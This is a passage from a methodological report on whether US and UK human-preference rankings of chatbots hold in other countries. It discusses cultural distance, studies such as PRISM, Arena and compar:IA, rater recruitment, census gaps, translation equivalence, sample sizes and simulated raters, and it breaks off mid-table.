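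Fairness can justify reporting a group's results separately even if the group barely affects the average. Suppose 2% of adults use a screen reader, and model A wins 30% of comparisons among them but 50% among everyone else. Leaving them out changes A's overall win rate by 0.4 percentage points, so an evaluator following the rule for averages would ignore them. Yet A would be a poor choice for a public service that screen-reader users depend on. About 100 comparisons between A and its main rival would measure the group's preference to within 9 or 10 points, enough to detect a gap of that size. A random sample would need about 5,000 raters to include that many screen-reader users, so the evaluator should recruit them directly, for example through organizations for blind people, and give their votes a 2% share in the overall ranking.

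## Judging whether a US and UK ranking holds in other countries

HUMAINE recruited raters only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Anyone who uses its ranking in Brazil or India assumes that people there would vote like Americans and Britons with the same characteristics. A few studies are relevant to that assumption, though none tests it directly.

### What transfer requires

An evaluator with votes from Americans can estimate a result for another country by weighting each age group by its share of that country's population, as in post-stratification. In the earlier age example, model A's win rates of 60%, 52% and 44% in the youngest, middle and oldest groups gave 51.3% for US adults. In a younger country, where these groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of adults, the same votes give 0.45 × 60 + 0.35 × 52 + 0.20 × 44 = 54.0%.

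That figure is correct only if people of each age in the other country choose A as often as Americans of the same age do. If A's win rate there were 6 points lower in every age group, the true figure would be 48.0% and B would win, but no one could detect the error from the American votes.

Weighting can correct for differences in countries' demographic makeup, but not for differences in preferences between people of the same demographic group in different countries. Recording more characteristics helps only if they mean the same thing in both places. Age does, but a university degree is less comparable, because graduates are a small elite in some countries and nearly half of young adults in others. HUMAINE's political groups have no equivalent abroad, since only the United States has Republicans and Democrats. Americans of Indian descent can't stand in for people in India either, because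 they or their families emigrated and they use chatbots in an American setting.

Two countries are barely better than one for estimating how much a model's win rate varies across countries. Suppose model A's win rate differs by 2 points between the US and the UK, and the two are random draws from all countries. Even with no chance error in the votes, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across countries runs from about 0.6 to 45 points. The US and the UK are also far from a random draw, since they share a language and much of their culture.

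### How close the US and UK are to each other

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, used a statistic from genetics to measure the cultural distance between countries. Their data came from World Values Survey interviews with 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. The survey covers subjects such as family, religion and politics.

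The statistic compares how often two people disagree when both come from the same country and when they come from the two countries combined. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other answer yes to a question, two people from the same country disagree 48% of the time, and two from the combined population disagree 50% of the time. The distance on that question is (0.50 − 0.48) / 0.50 = 0.04. It would be 0 if the countries answered identically and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The researchers averaged the distances over all the questions.

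For a yes-or-no question that splits evenly overall, the gap between two countries' shares of "yes" answers is the square root of the distance, so a distance of 0.10 does not mean twice the gap of 0.05. The last column of the table converts the distances to these gaps to make them easier to interpret.

| Country | Cultural distance from the US | Equivalent gap on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
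| Canada | 0.026 | 16 points |
| Australia | 0.035 | 19 points |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 21 points |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 27 points |
| France | 0.079 | 28 points |
| India | 0.093 | 30 points |
| Japan | 0.115 | 34 points |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 36 points |
| China | 0.150 | 39 points |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 42 points |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points |

Only Canada, Australia and Singapore are culturally closer to the United States than Britain is. Britain is also further from China (0.172) than the United States is, so adding British raters to an American sample does not bring the sample closer to Chinese culture.

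Two countries at about the same distance from the United States can be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both a little over 0.10 from it but 0.261 apart. Countries also vary internally. The average distance between regions of India is 0.11, greater than India's distance from the United States.

These distances show where it is riskiest to assume that a US and UK ranking holds, but they can't be used to predict how much the ranking will change. For example, people who disagree about religion may still prefer the same answer to a question about spreadsheets.

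Measures of cultural distance can also help an evaluator judge a finding that countries agree. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* applies an updated version of one such measure to Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments in many countries and found little variation between them. The paper argues that the project's methods may partly explain that result. For chatbots too, agreement between countries is more convincing when the countries are culturally distant and each has enough raters to reveal a difference.

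### Three reasons for a ranking to change abroad

A model can rank lower in another country because it writes the local language badly, because people there ask about subjects it handles less well, or because they have different tastes. A developer would fix bad Portuguese differently from an overly familiar tone. The cause also helps predict whether the lower rank will last, since the next version of a model may write the language better, whereas tastes probably change more slowly.

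An evaluator can separate the three reasons by keeping more of the comparison the same in both countries:

| Design | Same in both countries | What can still change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People write their own prompts in their own language | The models | Language quality, topics and taste |
| People see answers to translated versions of the same prompts | The models and prompts | Language quality and taste |
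| People judge careful translations of the same answers | The prompts and answers | Taste, and flaws in the translation |
| People in two countries judge the same answers in a shared language | The prompts, answers and wording | Taste, and how fluent the raters are |

In an invented example, model A wins 55% of comparisons in the United States and 45% in Brazil, where people write their own prompts in Portuguese. When Brazilians judge the models' Portuguese answers to the American prompts, A wins 48%. When they judge professional translations of the original English answers, A wins 53%. Differences in topic then account for 3 points of the 10-point gap, the quality of A's Portuguese for 5, and differences in taste for 2. The split is approximate because a model might write better Portuguese about cooking than about law.

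A model's style can also change with the language. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Claude 12 prompts in six languages, three times each. The answers averaged 266 words in French, 213 in English and 205 in German. Some of this difference is due to the languages themselves, since German joins words that French keeps apart. Lists appeared in 75% of French answers and 64% of German ones, a difference of only four answers out of 36 per language. If the difference in length is real, a model could do better in French just because raters everywhere like longer answers.

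### English speakers from 75 countries

PRISM covers more countries than any other study here that records who its raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

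Using one language removes most of the effect of language quality, but it doesn't separate the effect of topic from that of taste. Topics did differ between demographic groups. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the choice of topic. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the relationships were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

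Kirk and colleagues ranked the models within each region, using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

Chance could explain much of this movement. The US and UK samples had quotas of at least 300 people each, which left no more than 900 for the rest of the world. Kirk and colleagues recruited the remaining participants through 33 national studies, an average of at most 27 people per country. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that any of them could come first. Scores from a regional group of one or two hundred people would also shift a lot by chance.

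The subject of the conversation changed models' ranks almost as much as region did. Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything but poorly on controversial subjects, and Zephyr, a small open model, did the reverse. Claude 2's rank changed by up to six places. A region's ranking could therefore differ from the overall one because people there discussed different subjects.

The ranking was partly stable across regions. Cohere's Command, first overall, placed in the top five in every region, and the last-placed model never rose more than one place. The regional rankings differed much less on which models were weak than on the order of those in the middle.

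The study also examined how the choice of sample affects which model wins. The researchers imagined a small group choosing one model for everyone, based on the group's average ratings. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample, and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. They then checked how much other people liked the chosen model, and repeated the process for the UK.

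Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men also chose models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose models that the population overall liked slightly more than those chosen by mixed groups, but that people who were not white liked less. The overall average therefore did not show the loss to people who had no say in the choice. People in every other country likewise have no say in a US and UK ranking.

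No model satisfied most people even within one country. The model that Americans chose most often, competing against three others, was the favorite in only 45% of its opening rounds. The researchers ran this exercise only within the US and UK samples. Repeating it with Americans choosing for participants from Africa or Asia would test more directly whether a ranking holds in other countries, although the regional samples are small.

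PRISM has other limits as a guide to whether a ranking holds in other countries. People who join a British research panel and write fluent English may differ from most people in their country. The 1,500 participants lived in only 38 countries, and some had moved away from where they were born. All 21 models are now obsolete, and they were instructed to keep answers to 50 words, which left little room for preferences about length or formatting to show.

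### The same answers in five countries

The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside their Community Alignment dataset isolates taste better. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants in every country chose between the same answers, which professionals translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so neither a model's grasp of the language nor the choice of topic could affect the result.

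Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they prepared two answers expressing opposite values and one balanced between them, and added an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from research on world values. The first contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. A person grieving a loss, for example, might prefer an answer that appeals to faith or one that says healing takes time. The second contrasts self-expression with "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first.

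Each choice scored 1 for the secular or self-expressive answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one. In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction, with many people leaning toward tradition and many leaning away from it. If people differ this much within each country, nationality is a poor guide to what any one person wants.

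However, the spread exaggerates how much people differ, because each person saw only 20 prompts, about seven on each of these two dimensions. If everyone had identical tastes and picked among the three answers at random, the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and most people would score between 0.2 and 0.8. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the variation is stable.

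Countries can differ from each other even when people within each country vary widely. Nationality, like age or education, can predict individual choices poorly and still change which model wins. The survey's main result describes how individuals vary, so it doesn't show how much the countries' averages differ.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, and the researchers report that these answers matched only 41% of human preferences. To get that figure, they took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so it does not measure how often people liked the models' answers.

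Under this rule, a person far more secular than every model counts as matched, while someone slightly more traditional than the most traditional model does not. Adding one unusually traditional model would lower the threshold and raise the percentage. The 41% is therefore good evidence that models lean in one direction, but a poor measure of how many people they satisfy. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. A model's English answers are therefore an unreliable guide to the values it expresses in other languages.

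The similarity of model answers can make a ranking seem to hold in more countries than it does. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from the same model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Raters in two countries may agree on which secular answer is better, even if many raters in one country would have preferred a religious answer that no model offered.

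The five countries also cover a limited cultural range. India is the furthest from the United States, at a cultural distance of 0.093. The survey provides no evidence about China, Nigeria, Indonesia or Egypt.

### Arena votes by language

Arena has votes in far more languages than either survey, but all three reasons for a ranking to change are mixed together in its votes. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to votes grouped by language, language family and type of task. Across language families, each of the top five models ranked on average 5 to 14 places away from its overall position. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

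Moondra and colleagues conclude that language is the main source of disagreement on Arena. They found that models' scores spread up to a hundred times more widely within language groups than overall, and that each group's ranking predicts its own votes much better than the overall ranking does. Small groups would produce both results by chance, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

The researchers included any group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes on 52 models give each model about two comparisons. Even if voters chose at random, a quarter of models with two comparisons would win both and a quarter would lose both. The Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate for a model that always wins or always loses, so its score gets more extreme until the software stops. A huge spread in scores can therefore come from too few votes rather than strong agreement.

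The predictions have a similar problem, because the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. With 52 adjustable scores and only 50 votes, a ranking can agree with nearly every vote, even if people voted at random. The researchers give the example of Italian creative writing, where the formula ranked four models in order although voters had compared them only as two separate pairs.

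Random groups of votes produced smaller spreads than the language groups. This counts against chance as the explanation only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. A fairer test would fit a ranking to most of each language's votes and use it to predict the rest. The evaluator could also draw random groups of English votes, each the size of the Thai or Romanian group, and see how much their rankings vary.

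Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single leaderboard with a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one fits each vote. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. The researchers interpret this as evidence that most users fall into one of five clusters of preference.

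Five unrelated rankings would do about as well. If each is confident about nearly every pair, each has an even chance of favoring the winner of any vote, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%. A confident ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote, because one of the two always favors the winner. One of the five-ranking portfolios has rankings based on Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on math, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on specialist knowledge. These are unlikely to represent the tastes of Arena's mostly English-speaking voters.

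The researchers also propose a portfolio of six language models, which they estimate would satisfy about twice as many voters as the top six in the overall ranking. Offering people several models with different strengths is sensible, but most voters never saw most of these models, so the estimate uses the same small-group rankings to guess what each voter would have liked.

Moondra and colleagues also understate the gap between the leading models. They convert a 50-point difference on Arena's website into a 53% chance that the higher-rated model wins, but on Arena's scale that difference means a 57% chance.

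First places in individual languages need similar caution. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), the developer's own report on a Chinese model, states that the model was among the top seven on Arena overall in May 2025 but first in Chinese, French and Spanish. Arena let models share a place when it could not separate them, and three models shared second place overall. A single language has fewer votes than the overall ranking, so more models can tie for first, as in SEAL Showdown's regional results. The model may have been unusually good in those three languages, but its rank alone doesn't establish that.

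### Story morals in 14 languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied how the moral of a story is stated, a task where one might expect culture to matter a great deal. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated each summary into 14 languages. Prolific participants from the matching countries wrote three morals for each version, 588 in total.

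Two people who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who did not. On a computer measure of similarity in meaning, pairs from different languages averaged 0.42, and sharing a language added 0.011. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a second survey, readers chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. The morals varied in whether they belonged to the story the reader had just read and whether they came from the reader's own language and country. Readers strongly preferred morals that belonged to the story and only slightly preferred those from their own culture. They preferred morals written by GPT-4o to human ones in every condition.

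The finding that a moral's fit to the story mattered more than culture is only limited evidence that a chatbot ranking holds across countries. Readers in any country would probably reject a moral taken from a different story, because it is usually a bad answer. Answers from two leading chatbots rarely differ that much in fit, since both normally address the question. When two answers fit equally well, a slight cultural preference could still decide which one readers choose.

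The survey was also too small to compare individual countries. It collected just over 2,100 choices, or about 150 per language, split among several kinds of pair. Machine translation may have removed some differences in tone. Participants again came from an online panel, and panel members in different countries may be more alike than the countries' general populations are. Even so, readers in 14 languages liked the AI-written morals, which suggests that people in many cultures respond to some of the same qualities.

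### Evidence that rankings stay stable

The best evidence that rankings are stable across countries comes from France. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that works like Arena. The site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mainly from French speakers.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ranked 116 models from 137,293 French-language votes. For the 49 models that Arena also ranked, the rank correlation with Arena's overall ranking was 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in five pairs of these models are in the same order in both rankings.

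The correlation with Arena's French ranking was no higher, at 0.78 across 40 models. If French speakers had distinctive tastes, or if models differed greatly in how well they wrote French, the two French rankings should agree better with each other than with one dominated by English. The comparison is imperfect because it covers different sets of models and the French Arena ranking rests on fewer votes. It still suggests that the disagreement between the sites comes mostly from chance, different dates and different voters, and little from language.

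The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines automated benchmarks and uses no votes, predicted the French ranking nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.72 across 38 models. More capable models tend to win in both countries, which keeps the broad order stable.

Two rankings can correlate highly across many models and still differ at the top. In the French votes, two of the top three models came from Mistral, a French company. This apparent local preference was at least partly a preference for heavy formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting such as bold text and lists, Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 15th and Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, though clear formatting may also be part of a good answer. National loyalty is an unlikely explanation because voters did not know which company's model had written each answer.

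Slovenia provides weaker evidence in the same direction. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports votes from an arena for Slovene, a language with two million speakers. The newest models from the leading international companies came top in January 2026, and Zlatorog, a model built for Slovene, was 23rd. Zlatorog's exact place is uncertain because it had only 166 votes, so its win rate is known only to within about 8 points. Still, the set of leading models was evidently no different for Slovene speakers.

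*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares human votes on Arena with the choices of eight AI judges, language models that pick the better answer. Across 13 languages, the judges agreed with people between 61% and 84% of the time. In 10 of the 13, a single setting for turning the judges' scores into a ranking worked about as well as one tuned to the language. Large differences in taste between languages would probably have required different settings. English made up about 58% of the prompts, and some languages had fewer than 200, so the estimates for those languages were noisy.

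Even culturally close countries can disagree about which model is best. In the votes on marketing ideas in *Creativity Benchmark*, Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favored OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. The best model usually had no more than a 57% chance of beating the worst, so a small difference in taste, or random variation, was enough to change which model came first.

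Together, these studies support using a US and UK ranking abroad to rule out weak models, at least in Europe. They give much less support for using it to choose between the leading models. If A beats B 70% of the time among American and British raters, A's win rate elsewhere would have to be more than 20 points lower to reverse the result. If A wins 52% of the time, a 3-point drop would be enough to reverse it, and the evidence doesn't rule out a difference that small.

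### Length, directness and tone

None of these studies isolates differences between countries in how long, blunt or warm people want answers to be. The French votes come closest. After adjusting for the other features they measured, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more bold text, more varied vocabulary and greater length won slightly more often. A typical difference in vocabulary raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and a typical difference in length raised it to 52%. Arena has made similar adjustments to its own votes, but it measures the features differently, so we can't compare the figures to find out whether French voters care more about length than Arena's other voters do.

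Existing votes are a poor measure of people's tastes in length and directness, because models that write long answers also differ in many other ways. A better test would show people in several countries the same content in a short and a long version, or in a blunt and a polite one. Directness would be harder to test than length, because a translator who makes a blunt sentence sound natural in Japanese may also make it polite.

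## Running the evaluation in several countries and reporting disagreement

An evaluator has to ask people in Brazil or India to find out whether a ranking holds there. The steps follow the same order as in a single-country evaluation, but the panels have fewer people, the population figures are often older, and every question has to work in more than one language.

### Recruiting raters outside the US and UK

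Kirk and colleagues recruited people for PRISM through Prolific, which could supply census-matched samples only for the UK and the US. Prolific's members elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America, and on some continents most members came from a few countries. A single study open to all of Africa or Asia would have filled up with people from whichever country had the most active members, so the researchers ran a separate study in each country.

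A larger budget does not guarantee a representative sample. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues hired raters through a data-labeling company at $28 to $90 an hour and asked for samples that mirrored each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The company could usually invite the right mix, but some groups took part less often than others. Even after a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, 69% of the raters in India were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and 4% were 55 or over. Raters over 55 had serious difficulty with the software and needed help by video call. An evaluator should therefore set quotas for completed tasks rather than invitations, and budget for technical support.

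Studies run in English miss even more people. Community Alignment's raters compared answers in their own languages, but they had to read instructions in English and explain their choices in English so that the company's staff could check them, so everyone who took part knew some English. In India, 82% of raters had finished post-secondary education, far above the share of all Indian adults. Balancing the sample by age, gender and ethnicity lowered that figure only to 74%. To reach people who don't know English, an evaluator needs instructions, support staff and quality checkers in each language.

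A fieldwork company such as YouGov can do much of this work. Its samples for the separate survey of translated answers matched each country's population by education, unlike Community Alignment's samples.

YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up online, so a "nationally representative" sample matches the population only on the listed characteristics. Indian participants could choose the language they answered in and split evenly between Hindi and English. But only about 44% of Indians gave Hindi as their mother tongue in the last census, and native speakers of languages such as Tamil or Bengali had to answer in a second language or not take part. Before signing a contract, an evaluator should ask which languages the company offers, which quotas it usually has to relax, and whether it buys participants from other panels.

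People without internet access need an interviewer with a tablet to take part, which costs far more than an online survey. That expense makes sense if the target population is all adults, but not if it is current chatbot users, who are already online.

### Population figures in India, Nigeria and France

Weighting requires reliable counts for each country, and many countries lack them.

| Country | Latest census | Main gap | Substitutes |
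|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2011, with a new one under way | Old figures for education and language | UN estimates by age and sex; national household surveys |
| Nigeria | 2006, with no date for the next | Old figures for everything; none for religion or ethnicity | UN estimates by age and sex; household and opinion surveys |
| France | A sample of the population every year | No question on ethnicity | Country of birth of each person and their parents |

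India postponed its 2021 census because of the pandemic. Census workers began visiting homes in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand on December 1, 2026, according to IANS's *Census 2027* (2026). They will visit the remaining states between January 25 and February 28, 2027. Ranjan's *Census 2027* (2026) reports that this census will also count castes beyond the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups listed in India's constitution for special protection. No census has done so since independence. Until the detailed results come out, evaluators will have to combine the 2011 census figures with newer surveys.

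Nigeria's government postponed its 2023 census indefinitely and had set no new date by late June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). Planners rely on projections of well over 200 million people. The 2006 census did not ask about religion. Hassan-Wuyo (2026), in *Religious population claims*, reports that a Christian leader from the north has asked the government to include religion in the next census because no official figures exist. An evaluator can use an opinion survey to weight Nigerian raters by religion, but has no recent count to check the survey against.

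France has recent census figures, but the census does not ask about ethnicity. In 2025 Insee, the national statistics office, added a question about where people's parents were born. The question is optional, and about 80% of people answered it that year, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace*. In 2026, unions and rights groups urged people to leave it blank. If children of immigrants are more likely to follow that advice, the census will undercount them.

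Parents' birthplace is still a better substitute for ethnicity than a person's own immigrant status. Community Alignment divided its French raters into immigrants and non-immigrants, which puts someone born in Paris to Senegalese parents in the same group as someone whose family has lived in Brittany for centuries. *Trajectoires et origines 2* (2026), based on a national survey, separates immigrants, children of two immigrants, children of mixed couples and people with no recent migrant ancestry. Region of origin matters too, since the survey found that people with roots in North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa face more discrimination in work, housing and health than other people of immigrant origin.

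The measured number of immigrants can change for reasons unrelated to migration. Insee (2026) reports a break in its immigration figures. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of immigrants who answered the census online rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 points for other people. An evaluator comparing rankings over time should avoid mixing population figures from before and after such a break.

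An evaluator can use the bias formula to decide how much effort to spend on updating census figures. Suppose an old census overstates the share of people under 35 by 8 percentage points, and model A's win rate is 10 points higher among them than among older people. The error is 0.08 × 10, or 0.8 points. If the study leaves out a language group that makes up 20% of the population, and A's win rate is 15 points lower in that group than in the rest of the population, the error is 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. Adding a language can therefore reduce the error more than updating the age figures.

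### Asking the same question in every language

Comparisons between countries are valid only if a question means the same thing to raters in different groups or languages. This condition is called measurement equivalence, and a correct translation does not guarantee it.

Translating a rating question can change its meaning. In English, an answer can be "helpful" because it solves the problem or because it sounds willing to help. French usually uses *utile* for something useful and *serviable* for an obliging person. Suppose model A is warm but vague, and model B is curt but exact. Asked which answer is more helpful, some English speakers will choose A for its manner, while a French version that uses *utile* steers people toward B. The two countries could then rank the models differently even if their tastes were identical.

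When raters choose an overall winner, the question "Which answer would you rather have received?" is easier to translate. For narrower questions, it helps to describe the quality instead of naming it, as in "Which answer did more to solve your problem?"

A separate problem is that people in some countries use the ends of a rating scale freely, while people in others stay near the middle. Suppose 60% of raters in one country prefer A, and A's average score there is 4 points higher than B's on a 100-point scale. In a second country, 58% prefer B, but people there use the whole scale, so B leads by 10 points. Averaging the two countries' scores puts B ahead by 3 points, although raters choose A 51% of the time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sliding scale makes people harder to compare than rankings would.

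Asking people to choose between two answers avoids most of this, but they may still differ in how readily they call a tie. If A wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties in each of two countries, and a tie counts as half a win, its average score is 59% in a country where 10% of votes are ties and 56% in one where 40% are. An evaluator should therefore report the share of ties and A's share of the remaining votes separately.

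An evaluator can check for measurement equivalence before the main study:

1. Two translators work independently and then settle their differences with someone who knows the purpose of each question.
2. About ten people in each country explain in their own words what the question asked and why they chose their answer.
3. Bilingual raters receive one language or the other at random. If their results differ, the wording is a likely cause. The Indian survey can't provide this test because participants chose their own language, so the two groups probably also differed in education.
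4. Raters in each country judge a few pairs in which one answer is clearly worse, such as a cake recipe offered in reply to a question about taxes. Failures reveal confusing instructions as well as careless raters.

Evaluations with several questions also need to check whether those questions suit each country. HUMAINE's four specific questions came from an American pilot, but in Brazil trust might belong with warmth rather than safety. Repeating the pilot there would show whether the same four groupings hold.

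### Including answers with different outlooks

Raters can't show a preference for an answer that nobody offers them, so similar answers from every model can hide disagreement.

Adding more answers from the same model is an inefficient remedy. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%, which is the average Zhang and colleagues found across 21 models. Reaching 60% would take more than 20 answers, too many for a rater to read.

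The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a model to write four answers together and told it to "represent diverse values", without naming any. On average, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing an answer that reflected "survival" values rose from 30% to 53%.

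They then tested whether a model could learn a value from the resulting choices. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition, and they fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. When the answers were drawn independently, the fine-tuned models expressed the value barely more than the original models did, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the answers were negatively correlated and came from a single model, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, so they measure how well the models learned the value and don't show whether people would like the results.

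Community Alignment applies the method to human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In each comparison, a rater picked the best of four answers. For the opening message, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and one was the model's ordinary reply. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, and raters explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same prompt.

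The dataset can't rank language models because a single Llama model wrote all the answers. Its ready-made prompts don't cover health, politics or emotional problems, where values might matter most, although raters could raise other subjects in their own prompts.

A leaderboard has to compare the answers models normally give, but the evaluator can add a few prompts with deliberately varied answers in each country. If 30% of raters choose a traditional answer that none of the leading models offers, the evaluator should report this beside the ranking. Local readers should check the varied answers first, because a model asked for a traditional view may produce a caricature. It also helps to let raters reject every answer and write what they wanted, as Zhang and colleagues did in an early study with about 200 people per country.

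### How many comparisons each group needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a true win rate of 55% from an even split, using the usual 5% threshold and accepting a 20% risk of missing the difference. For one pair of models in one group, the number of comparisons required is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 20% risk. The formula covers only votes with a winner, so if 10% of votes are ties, the evaluator needs about 870 votes. Weighting raises the number further because the 780 is the effective sample size.

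Showing that two countries differ from each other takes more comparisons, because both countries' win rates contain chance error. If model A wins 55% in one country and 50% in the other, the evaluator needs about 1,560 comparisons in each to show the difference.

Testing all 378 pairs of 28 models separately would take about 295,000 comparisons per group, or roughly £660,000 at HUMAINE's rate of pay. Estimating all the ratings jointly, for example with a Bradley–Terry model, takes far fewer comparisons, because two models' results against shared opponents also help to show which of the two people prefer.

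If the models are closely matched and raters see every pair equally often, the joint model needs about 780 comparisons times one less than the number of models:

| Models | Pairs | Comparisons, testing pairs separately | Comparisons, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 6 | 15 | 11,700 | 3,900 |
| 28 | 378 | 295,000 | 21,000 |

For 28 models, the saving is a factor of 14. It holds only if a single skill score predicts how each model does against every other. An evaluator can test this by collecting extra votes on a few pairs and comparing the results with the predictions.

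Even 21,000 comparisons per country is nearly the size of the original HUMAINE study. Existing rankings seem good enough to rule out weak models, at least in Europe, so a multi-country study could start with a small screening round and then concentrate on the top six models. With this design, five countries would need about 19,500 comparisons in total, or somewhat more to allow for ties and weighting.

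Partial pooling across countries can reduce the error further, but it also makes countries look more alike. Suppose true win rates typically vary by 3 percentage points between countries. The simple formula for partial pooling then gives a country's own n votes a weight of n/(n + k), where k is 0.25/0.03², or about 278. If A wins 40% of 100 comparisons in Nigeria and 52% overall, the Nigerian votes get a weight of only about a quarter, and the pooled estimate for Nigeria is 48.8%. A reader who sees only the 48.8% might conclude that Nigerians are close to average, when the study has little data on their preferences.

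### Why simulated raters can't fill the gaps

When a group is hard to recruit, an evaluator could ask a language model to answer as its members would. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested this in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They used data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They then gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families each person's demographic profile, usually with their position on a left–right scale, and asked the models to choose between the same pairs.

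In Chile, the simulated choices matched the real person's between 51% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On held-out choices, the best simulation reached 61%. Predicting that everyone would pick the proposal that was more popular overall was right 68% of the time. Agreement was 65% to 69% in France and 57% to 64% in Brazil. The proposals differed between countries, so these figures don't show that the models understand French people better.

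The simulated people were also far too similar to one another. The researchers placed real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's, or 6% to 32% of the standard deviation.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. In Chile, when the prompt gave a person's politics only as a number, one Qwen3 model's left–right divide was the reverse of the real one (correlation about −0.44). Labeling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to about +0.41, but agreement with individual Chileans rose by only 4 points and the simulated population became even less varied.

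The study tested choices between policies, not between chatbot answers, and used downloadable models instead of the strongest available. Its results are still a good reason not to fill in a missing group with simulated votes. Simulated voters would probably agree with each other too much, and their preferences could depend on the wording of the prompt. With thousands of simulated votes, the margins of error would also be narrow but would not account for either problem.

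Simulated votes can supplement real ones if the evaluator uses the real votes to measure and correct the simulation's errors, but the gain is small. If choices split about evenly and simulated votes agree with real ones 57% of the time, the correlation between them is 0.14. Even an unlimited number of simulated votes would then improve precision only as much as recruiting 2% more real raters. At 69% agreement, the improvement would be equivalent to recruiting about 17% more.

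MRP also estimates the preferences of groups with few or no raters, but it uses votes from real people who share some of those groups' characteristics. If a study has no raters from a country, the report should leave that country blank. Simulated raters are more useful for finding faults in the software and analysis before the study begins.

### One average or several rankings

A single international average requires a decision about how much each country counts. In this invented example, the population shares are approximate:

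| Country | A's win rate against B | Share of the five countries' adults |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 17% |
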